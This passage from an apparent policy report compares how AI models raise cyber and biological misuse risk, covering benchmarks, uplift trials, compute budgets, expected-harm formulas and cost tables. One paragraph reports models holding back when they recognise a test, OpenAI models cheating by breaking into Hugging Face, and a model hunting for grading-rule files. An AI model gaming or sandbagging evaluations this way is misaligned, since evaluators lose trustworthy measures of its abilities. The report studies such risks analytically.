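Analysts can try to make scores comparable by normalising them to a common scale. They could try this with GPT-5.5, which has results on both the virology test and the network range.

| Scale | Virology | Network range | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to experts | 52% ÷ 22% = 2.4 | 20–30% ÷ 100% = 0.2–0.3 | Biology |
| Human time for the task | Up to 30 minutes | About 20 hours | Cyber |
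| Share of the attack chain | 52% of 1 stage in 6 = 9% | 22 of 32 steps = 69% | Cyber |

Calculating the ratio to experts requires a human success rate on the cyber range. The table uses 100%, on the assumption that an expert with enough time always finishes. If experts under some time limit finished only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5's ratio would be between 2 and 3, and cyber might rank first.

The ratio also depends on how hard a test is for people, as Reflection AI's biology results show. The human figures in the next table come from SecureBio. The virology figure is the experts' actual score, and the others are slightly above the experts' average or median.

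| Biology test | Best model | Human figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 31% | 2.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 59.3% | 33% | 1.8 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 56.4% | 21.1% | 2.7 |
| World-Class Biology | 47.9% | 14% | 3.4 |

World-Class Biology has the lowest score and the highest ratio. Using it to represent biology would make the domain look almost twice as alarming as using the molecular biology test. If the ratio can't rank four tests within one domain consistently, it is a weak basis for comparing domains.

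Human time has a clearer meaning, because a 20-hour task usually requires more planning and more recovery from mistakes than a 30-minute one. But the analyst has to decide how reliably a model must finish a task for it to count. The table includes anything GPT-5.5 finished in at least a fifth of its attempts. With a cut-off of half, the range would still count for Mythos Preview but not for GPT-5.5. The time a task takes also has no fixed relation to its danger. Laboratory cells take days to grow even for an expert, and a single short answer might save a novice months of failed experiments.

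The share of the chain comes closest to measuring the risk, because an attacker normally has to complete every stage, but it is also the easiest scale to change by redrawing the chain. If an analyst divides a ransomware attack into five stages (break-in, movement through the network, theft, avoiding defenders and collecting the ransom) and the range covers two of them, GPT-5.5's share falls from 69% to 28%. If the analyst also gives GPT-5.5 full credit for biological planning, because earlier models already saturated the planning questions, its biology share rises from 9% to 25%. Together, these choices reduce the gap between the two domains from 60 percentage points to 3 for the same model.

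Average progress can also hide whether an attack succeeds. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps but never completed all 32 in its 10 runs. A half-finished intrusion may still do damage, for instance if the attacker has already copied passwords, but the harm is not proportional to the number of steps completed. To use such results in a risk estimate, an analyst needs a probability for each stage, which requires evidence beyond the scores.

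### Combining several tests into an index

A cross-domain index combines several tests into one number for each domain. Its builder must choose the tests, convert their scores to one scale and decide how much each should count. In Reflection AI's results, the model Kimi K3 averages 54.4% across all four biology tests in the table above, and Beam averages 49.9%. Across the two tests about viruses and human pathogens, Beam averages 56.5% and Kimi K3 55.3%. The choice of tests alone reverses the order. Both choices are defensible, since someone who wants to measure general skill in biology would use all four tests, while someone concerned about dangerous pathogens might prefer the two.

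A popular way to convert scores is to give the weakest model 0, the strongest 100 and the others values in between. On the human pathogen test, where scores ran from 48.3% to 61%, an index value of 50 would mean about 55%, far above the experts' score. On the hacking challenges, where models solved between 6 and 31, it would mean 18 or 19 challenges, most of them probably easy or medium. The strongest model gets 100 in both domains, however dangerous it is. The index can help a buyer or regulator see which models are ahead in a domain, but it doesn't show which domain is worse.

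The builder can avoid that problem by defining the ends of the scale independently of the models being compared, for example by setting 100 as a complete attack without human help. The analyst then has to decide what counts as equally advanced in biology and cyber, and that decision will appear in the index as if it were a result. Anyone who publishes such an index should also publish the separate scores and weights, so that readers can substitute their own weights.

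### Trials with people

A benchmark tests the model alone. Measuring uplift requires people and a comparison group.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. Of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together model the production of a virus. The models were from mid-2025 and had their safety classifiers off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

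Success meant completing three core tasks. Four people in the model group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference with so few successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Finding no significant difference in such a trial is poor evidence that there was no difference.

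The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also had the higher completion rate on 21 of 22 smaller steps. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the planned comparison.

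Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with similar models on biology tasks that people do at a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, with a technical background and programming experience, worked either with or without models throughout on longer tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with models beat the experts.

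Both studies concern biology, novices and models from about the same time, so the difference in results probably comes mainly from the tasks. A model can supply missing facts, but it cannot do the laboratory work for a novice. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because they needed to watch somebody do the work. An analyst who took 4.16 as the uplift for biology would be applying a result from desk-based tasks to an attack that requires laboratory work.

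Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often outscored novices who used them. People ask the wrong questions and reject good answers, so a benchmark score can overstate what a novice would get from the model. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of participants' work. Novices may improve with practice.

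Anthropic has run trials in which participants write a protocol and graders score the result. Anterola and colleagues report that scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. The second ratio is just below 2, the level Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the ratios have no published confidence intervals, so both the rise and the later dip could be noise. For the newer Mythos Preview, Anthropic found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

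These ratios don't measure the same thing. A protocol that scores twice as high isn't twice as likely to work. The virus-recovery study that CSIS cites reported that the group with the model had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a workable protocol, but odds grow faster than probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% succeeded with the model, or 2.7 times the success rate. An analyst should convert uplift figures to success rates with and without the model before comparing them, and should not compare them if the data don't allow this.

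The cyber results above come from models working alone, so Mythos Preview's 60% cannot be compared with the 5.2%, which is the success rate of novices who had help. A cyber trial that matched the laboratory trial would randomly assign novices to attack a practice network with or without a model and count how many finished. The gap between the model's own score and the success rate of novices using it might be smaller than in biology, because the user has little to do when the model can run the whole attack. For an expert who could finish the range in 20 hours without a model, the uplift would be mostly saved time.

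Real cases give some idea of what such a trial might find. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in one month. This is stronger evidence of practical harm than any score on a simulated network, but it has no comparison group, so we don't know how many organisations he would have attacked with ordinary criminal tools.

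### How test conditions change the results

A model's score also depends on how much computing the evaluator allows. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including the 32-step range and 71 other cyber tasks. They measured computing in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and allowed up to 100 million per run on the range. Scores in cyber and several other fields rose substantially with larger budgets, and newer models gained the most. Anterola and colleagues report that in earlier tests on the range, scores rose by up to 59% when the budget increased from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

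A single score therefore describes a model with a particular budget. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets show what a well-funded attacker could do, while results at low budgets are more relevant to people with little money. They recommend reporting a curve of scores across budgets instead of one number. None of their seven benchmarks tests dangerous biology, so an analyst cannot assume that ten times the compute would raise a virology score as much as a cyber score.

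Feedback may widen that difference. In the cyber tests, the models learned whether they had succeeded and could try again. A real attacker gets similar feedback, because they can see whether a stolen password works. Someone working in a laboratory may wait days to learn that an attempt failed, and may get no clue about the cause. If each run on a network succeeds independently 20% of the time, five runs give a 67% chance of at least one success, but five attempts at laboratory work could take months.

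Scores also depend on the tools a model can use. Reflection AI asked the virology questions in a single turn with no tools, while models in the hacking challenges could run up to 1,000 commands. The company's test software was not tuned for cyber, and it concedes that better software could raise the scores considerably. The virology scores leave out 172 of the test's 279 questions because they require images. Beam scored 52% on the remaining 107. GPT-5.5 also scored 52% in April, but on a different test, because SecureBio had not yet released the current version.

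The way an evaluator counts refusals can change a score. SecureBio left refused questions out when it calculated GPT-6.2 Astra's 61%, while Reflection AI counted every response without the right answer as wrong. If a model refuses 10% of questions and gets 60% of the others right, it scores 60% by the first rule and 54% by the second. Evaluators who want to know what a model could do without safeguards should test a version that doesn't refuse, but those estimating the risk from the public version need to include refusals in the result.

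A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It may hold back on dangerous questions, which Anterola and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the dip with Opus 4.6. It may also try to cheat, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Because test awareness can lower or raise scores, an analyst cannot correct for it by adding a few points to every result.

Reflection AI searched its models' written reasoning for signs that they recognised they were being tested. In one set of biological design tasks, Beam looked for files that might contain the grading rules but found nothing useful, and another model that barely mentioned grading scored higher. The company warns that a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Finding no signs in the reasoning makes hidden awareness less likely but does not rule it out.

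### What the scores can support

Scores are most useful for tracking one domain over time with the same test and budget. On the 32-step range, with 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps in November 2025, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 averaged 22 in April. This rise is good evidence that models were getting better at long network attacks.

Virology scores also rose, from about 41% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 52% for GPT-5.5 and 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, though the new version of the test in July 2026 may account for part of the last rise. The rate of this increase, 20 percentage points in fifteen months, can't be compared with the rate of 11 steps in five months because steps and percentage points are different units.

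A low score can also rule out a danger for a while, if the test is easier than the real attack and the evaluator has given the model every advantage. A model that cannot get through an undefended practice network with ample computing power is unlikely to take over a defended one on its own. OpenAI used its tests of GPT-5.5 this way to argue that the model had not reached the Critical level. A high score doesn't show that a model could take over a real network, because the real network has defenders.

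Evaluators often make too few runs to rule out a danger. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success rate on the range as below 5%, though it completed none of its 10 runs. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would fail all ten runs in about one of every nine such tests. It takes 59 straight failures to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps also suggests that its rate was low, but only at the budget AISI allowed.

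Saturated tests can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. In biology, the best models have reached the top scores on planning questions and outscored experts in virology, so a developer who wants to show that a new model is safe needs evidence from laboratory trials of the later stages. The trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, longer than the three weeks available to the developer with eight people.

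## Estimating expected harm in cyber and in biology

Benchmark scores and trials mainly help estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. Estimating how much harm a model adds also requires knowing how many people will attempt attacks and how much damage each successful attack does. Researchers have estimated all three for cyber, though many of their figures are assumptions. For biology, they have modelled one narrow scenario and surveyed experts, and there are almost no real attacks to check the results against.

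### The formula

For one scenario, the formula is:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The harm a model adds is this product with the model minus the product without it. For several scenarios, an analyst calculates this difference for each one and adds up the results.

If criminals attack small clinics with ransomware 1,000 times a year, succeed 20% of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success, the expected harm is $200 million a year. A new model that raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 25% would raise expected harm to $300 million, an increase of $100 million. The extra attempts alone would add $40 million, and the higher success rate alone would add $50 million. The other $10 million comes from the combination, because the extra attacks also succeed more often. Estimating the two effects separately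 and adding them up misses this amount, and the gap grows with the size of the changes. If attempts and the success rate both doubled from their original levels, harm would rise by $600 million, but adding the separate effects would give only $400 million.

### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to fill in the formula when nobody has measured its parts. The team works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. With outside specialists, it applied the method to cyber in Murray, Quarks and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which Anterola and colleagues cite under Steve Barrett's name. The method has six steps:

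1. Choose the scenarios. Combining standard lists of attackers, targets and methods gave 560 possibilities. The team kept nine, favouring attacks with a history and dropping unrealistic ones and near-duplicates. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state.
2. Break each scenario into parts. The team split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year. It split the probability of success into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use.
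3. Estimate every part without AI, from incident reports, police data and case studies, and have a specialist check the result. To test this check, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.
4. Choose risk indicators. The team used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws.
5. Ask experts how each part would change with AI. The question takes the form: if this is the hardest benchmark task a model can reliably solve, how likely is an attacker with that model to complete this stage? Experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They then discuss their answers and revise them.
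6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every part from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results form a spread of possible yearly losses.

Because each draw uses a single expert, the simulation never combines one person's idea of a break-in with another's idea of the damage.

The baseline is uncertain even in cyber. Criminals publish little except their successes, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, so failed attempts are rarely recorded. Murray and colleagues relied mostly on data from the previous two or three years, when few attackers used AI. That suits a baseline without AI, but ransom payments can change wildly from one year to the next. The baseline will probably become harder to estimate, since newer incident records mix attacks that used AI with attacks that didn't.

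Asking the experts takes the most work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, which required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different security specialists.

### What the nine cyber scenarios showed

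In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without it. They rose the most for phishing by amateurs, because the simulated experts rated models as already useful to criminals for researching targets and writing personal emails. No single part of the formula explained the increases across scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because an attacker who strikes more often risks attracting the police.

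Murray and colleagues also estimated losses for a future AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and these were significantly higher still. The best models of October 2025 solved about 55% of Cybench, while those of late 2026 solve about 93%. At least on that benchmark, today's best models are closer to the team's future scenario than to its scenario for current AI.

The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large firms, where AI appeared to reduce the expected harm. One reason was that the simulated experts thought the tools of 2025 would hinder skilled attackers. The other was a side effect of how they stated their uncertainty. As an invented example, suppose a successful attack without AI costs between $1 million and $15 million, with a best guess of $2 million. The team calculates the average for quantities like this by adding the lowest value, four times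 the best guess and the highest value, then dividing by six, which gives $4 million. Now suppose an expert raises the best guess to $2.4 million with AI but gives a range of only $1 million to $4 million. The average falls by 39%, to about $2.4 million, even though the expert thinks attacks have become more costly, because the expert left out the rare expensive cases.

The simulated experts also differed from the human ones in the scenario that both groups covered. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be far too low.

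The human experts were not a reliable standard either. One gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Some gave narrow ranges even though their best guesses were far from everyone else's.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think they can help with setting priorities. Using them to set priorities still requires care, because the simulated experts may be less accurate in some scenarios than in others, which would change the scenarios' ranking as well as the totals. The team also assumed that attackers get past all of a model's safeguards and that defenders don't respond. It left out any link between the success rate and the number of attackers, though a higher success rate would presumably attract more criminals. The estimates probably also give too little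 weight to rare, extreme attacks, which experts find hard to include in an average.

### A dollar estimate for cyber

The nine scenarios don't add up to a figure for all cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues work down from a global total of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined British and American victim surveys with data on security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, so using reported losses as the baseline would make the starting figure about 30 times smaller.

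Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For each, they estimate how many extra attempts a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would cause if it were available through a public interface, and how many of those would succeed.

| Attack | Attempts a year without the model | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
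| Password phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
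| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of attack by the most capable groups | About 3,300 | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | | $67.9 billion |

In the first row, 20% of 80 million is 16 million extra attempts. If 12% succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. The first four rows cover attacks by the two least skilled tiers of criminals and add up to $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total.

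Mythos Preview's 60% success rate on AISI's 32-step network range is the only input that comes from testing a model. The total would be about $49.9 billion if the model had never completed the range, and about $79.9 billion if it had completed it on every run. Most of the estimate therefore depends on the assumption that a public model leads to 10% to 20% more phishing, fraud and common malware, rather than on measured capability.

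Even the 60% is doubtful, because the range has no defenders and the model starts inside the network. Anterola and colleagues also calculated the success rate by multiplying the probabilities of eight stages, and got 8.4%. They adapted those probabilities from the SaferAI team's ransomware scenario. They acknowledge the conflict between the two rates but do not resolve it. With 8.4% in place of 60%, the two rows for large firms would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

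The table also leaves out the harm a model could add by helping existing attackers. The formula compares all attacks with the model against all attacks without it, but the table counts only the extra attempts. This implies that the criminals behind the original 80 million phishing attempts gain nothing from the model. If existing attackers in the first six rows reached the same success rates as the new ones, the added harm would be about $164 billion, or 2.4 times the published figure.

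The assumptions about the most capable groups suited a model from spring 2026 better than they suit GPT-6 Astra and its successors, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cyber. Anterola and colleagues assumed that extra attacks on well-protected targets would almost always fail. If these attacks succeeded as often as the most capable groups' attacks do without AI, the figure in the last row would rise from $0.25 billion to $3.6 billion. If the number of attacks also doubled, it would rise to $90 billion. The number of attackers a model attracts, which no benchmark measures, can therefore matter far more than how well the model helps them.

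### Defence and release conditions

The $67.9 billion is a gross figure because it leaves out any benefit from defenders' use of AI. A model that can find software flaws can also help a company fix them. Anterola and colleagues tested what would happen if defensive AI offset some of the added harm from the two lowest tiers, where they judge defenders already use AI most.

| Share of low-skill added harm cancelled | Total added harm |
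|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | About $18.25 billion |

These figures count the benefit of defensive AI only against the additional attacks. The same tools would also stop some of the attacks that happen without the model, which cost $500 billion a year. If defensive AI prevented 14% of those losses, it would offset the entire $67.9 billion. Nobody has measured whether it prevents more or less than that, so the estimate can't show whether a public release makes cybercrime worse overall.

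For other release conditions, Anterola and colleagues apply their multipliers to each tier's added harm.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm | Range from the baseline's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
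| Vetted users | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use | Close to 0 | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multipliers for vetted users vary most across attacker tiers. The lowest tier, unskilled criminals, gets 0.001 because they will rarely pass an identity check. The highest tier, states, gets 0.09 because they can set up front companies or use stolen accounts. Vetting appears to remove more than 99% of the estimated harm because most of that harm comes from unskilled criminals.

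Anterola and colleagues give no source for these values. If vetting let through 5% of the harm from the two lowest tiers, instead of the 0.1% and 0.5% they assume, the figure for vetted users would rise from $0.32 billion to about $2.7 billion. Companies could check the assumed percentages by measuring how often false identities pass their vetting and how often criminals take over approved accounts.

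The ranges in the table are also too narrow, because they reflect only the uncertainty in the $500 billion total. The researchers chose the number of attempts, the success rates and the harm per success for each kind of attack so that the ten rows would add up to that total. They didn't run the simulation that the SaferAI method requires. Their estimate helps show which assumptions matter, but the 73% share attributed to unskilled crime is one of those assumptions rather than a finding.

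### Why biology has no matching figure

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biology, with casualties in place of dollars, but they don't calculate a result. They give no values for the number of attempts, the overall probability of success, or the harm. The yearly number of sophisticated biological attacks is close to zero. Nobody has observed a complete attack of the kind they model, so any casualty figure is hypothetical.

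Observed losses can reveal errors in cyber estimates. Murray and colleagues say that if a model implies AI has multiplied damages tenfold but yearly losses have hardly changed, its makers should review their inputs. Biology offers only a weak check, since the lack of attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. Fifty years without an epidemic is compatible with a yearly risk of 0.15%, which would produce such a period 93% of the time, but also with a yearly risk of 1%, nearly seven times as high, which would do so 61% of the time.

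The stages of an attack can at least be estimated one at a time. If an attacker must complete every stage, the analyst multiplies the probabilities. Take an abstract chain of five stages:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

One attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If a model makes the first stage certain, the chain becomes:

1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002

The chance of success has doubled, even though the four hard stages are as hard as before. Those stages keep the probability small, but they don't cancel the relative increase. Whether the increase matters depends on the other two parts of the formula.

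| Attempts a year | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year before | Expected deaths a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 million | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Anterola and colleagues argue that large gains in planning may not affect the real risk much while the physical stages remain difficult. But when the chances of completing each stage are multiplied together, a gain in planning raises the overall chance of success by the same proportion however difficult the other stages are, until planning is nearly certain to succeed. The best reason to watch the physical stages is that they have more room to improve. Perfecting a stage that attackers already complete 95% of the time would raise the overall chance of success by only about 5%, while perfecting one they complete 10% of the time would raise it tenfold. Anterola and colleagues also expect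 the physical barriers to weaken as laboratories automate more of their work.

### Alternative routes and linked stages

Some stages offer more than one way through. An attacker who fails by one route can try another, and the stage stops him only if every route fails. With two independent routes that each work 10% of the time, the chance of getting through is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

Replacing one of the 0.1 stages in the chain with this one nearly doubles the overall probability, from 0.0001 to 0.00019. Anterola and colleagues think that acquiring materials and delivering an agent both work this way, so an analyst who considers only one route for each will underestimate the risk. A safeguard that completely closes one route would lower the stage's probability from 0.19 to 0.1.

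The second route adds less to an attacker's chance of success if the same weakness, such as a lack of laboratory skill, defeats both. It may add nothing if trying one route rules out the other. Murray and colleagues treat that case separately because an attacker who must commit to one route has only that route's chance of success.

Teams that succeed at one stage are also more likely to succeed at the others, because every stage depends on skill. Suppose one team in ten is skilled and completes every stage, while the other nine fail at every stage. Each stage then has a 10% success rate across all teams. Multiplying the rates for two stages gives 1%, but the true rate is 10%, because the teams that pass the first stage also pass the second. With four stages, the same mistake understates the risk by a factor of 1,000. Experts therefore have to estimate the chance of success at each stage for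 a team that has already completed the earlier ones, and the analyst should make separate estimates for novices and trained scientists.

No published study has yet collected such estimates for the whole biological chain using a method that several companies accept. Anterola and colleagues describe the existing work. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) at RAND had teams write attack plans with or without a language model and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. But they scored whole plans rather than separate stages, and the models they used are long out of date. Anthropic's trials cover more of the laboratory work, but outsiders can't repeat them. A group led by FAR.AI, a research organisation, is working on better methods, and SaferAI is in charge of the risk models.

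### Attempts to fill the gap

The most detailed public estimate comes from Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) considers only the scenario in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. It excludes states, larger groups and attacks that don't spread from person to person.

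The model has six parts. It starts with the number of people in three groups: those with doctorates in laboratory biology, those with science degrees, and everyone else. It then estimates how many could make a virus, how many the authorities would catch or stop, and how many would try in a given year. The last two parts are the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic (about 20%) and the number of deaths if it does (about 2.5 million).

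Righetti then supposes that a future AI passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make a complex virus by 10 percentage points. In the second, it helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory. The estimates assume no new safeguards, and the figures in brackets are 90% intervals.

| | Without this AI | With this AI |
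|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly deaths, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Yearly deaths, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The reviewers were six experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). Their middle estimates were similar to Righetti's, but they had read the report first, which may have drawn their answers towards it. Righetti puts the cost of the added 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion. An AI that also helped people discover dangerous new viruses would raise the total to 50,000 deaths a year.

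Multiplying the central figures doesn't reproduce these totals. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths works out to 3,750 deaths a year, but the published figure is 2,000. The published figures come from a simulation and appear to be medians, which need not equal the product of the central inputs. Expected harm is an average, and a few very bad possibilities can pull an average far above the median. If the published 14,000 is the median of a distribution that is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the quoted interval implies an average of nearly 60,000, so using 14,000 as expected harm would understate it about fourfold, even if every input is right.

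The best available trial, a laboratory study by Hong and colleagues, suggests that models from mid-2025 didn't meet Righetti's first condition. Novices with models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without them. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better, so a gain of 10 points is unlikely for those models. The participants had less training than many science graduates, and current models are more capable, so the result doesn't settle whether a model from late 2026 would meet the condition.

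Surveys can estimate risk without modeling each stage. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

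Most participants didn't expect models to beat people on that test until after 2030, but a model had already done so. An expert who stands by the 1.5% should therefore now give an estimate closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%, unless the other conditions are still far from being met. The expert could also decide that doing well on the test means less than it had seemed to. Either way, most participants had misjudged how capable the models were when they answered, which is a reason to repeat the survey.

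The survey and Righetti's model both imply that capable AI would raise the yearly risk about five- to sevenfold, but the two estimates are not independent. The institute helped run Righetti's review, and both estimates rely on expert judgement because there is no record to use. They also cover different events. The survey includes epidemics caused by states and large groups, while Righetti's model includes smaller epidemics.

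In the institute's 2022 tournament, 169 participants estimated the chance of catastrophe from AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Both experts and superforecasters considered a biological catastrophe the least likely of the three, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. But the tournament ended that October, before ChatGPT came out, and it had no category for biological attacks that use AI.

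### How far the two estimates can be compared

Righetti's $100 billion figure for biology is larger than the $67.9 billion for cyber, but that doesn't show that biology is the greater danger. The cyber figure is for an AI model that existed in spring 2026 and covers ten kinds of attack, while the biological figure is for a hypothetical model and covers only one. The cyber figure also comes from multiplying single values, whereas the biological figure seems to be a median.

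A more informative calculation is how many people the average epidemic would have to kill for biology to add as much harm as cyber. The survey's median rose by 1.2 percentage points. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, that increase would match cyber's $67.9 billion a year if the average epidemic killed about 400,000 people. With the lowest estimate of the cyber baseline, the break-even point falls to about 80,000 deaths. That is below the survey's minimum of 100,000, so biology would add more harm whatever the size of the epidemic. With the highest estimate, the break-even point rises to about 800,000.

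These results apply only to a model that has all the capabilities in the survey and no effective safeguards against biological misuse. The developer with eight people would first have to find out whether its new model meets those conditions, and a three-week schedule leaves no time to do so for the laboratory stages.

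## Using analogies between cases and between domains

There have been almost no biological attacks, so people judging the risk often compare it with something that has already happened, such as a pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks. The developer with eight people could make several such comparisons in an afternoon. How useful each one is depends on why the known case turned out as it did.

### What makes an analogy sound

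An analogical argument concludes that a new case probably has a certain feature because a known case has it and the two cases share other features. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's other effects, and it turned out to be a good painkiller, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013).

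The number of shared features is a poor measure of an analogy's strength. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more closely today. But cold makes life harder, so this added similarity weakens the argument.

Courts also have to decide which similarities between cases matter. In 1932, the House of Lords held a ginger beer manufacturer liable when a customer fell ill from a dead snail in the bottle, partly because nobody could have examined the contents beforehand. A later court applied the principle to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a defective crane, even though a crane resembles a lift much more than a bottle does, because the injured workman had been able to inspect the crane and knew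 about its defects.

The philosopher Mary Hesse turned this idea into a test in 1966. An analogy passes if the shared features are causally connected to the outcome in the known case, and nobody has shown that an essential part of that connection is missing from the new case. Her test is a little too strict, because it would have ruled out Benjamin Franklin's 1749 prediction that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. Franklin based the prediction on twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, but he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points.

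Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, defends two requirements that are looser than Hesse's. The known case must have a clear connection, either statistical or causal, between the shared features and the outcome, and no critical difference may block the same connection in the new case. For misuse, Hesse's causal version is usually better because analysts want to know the effect of a change, such as releasing a model or adding a filter, and a correlation alone can't establish that.

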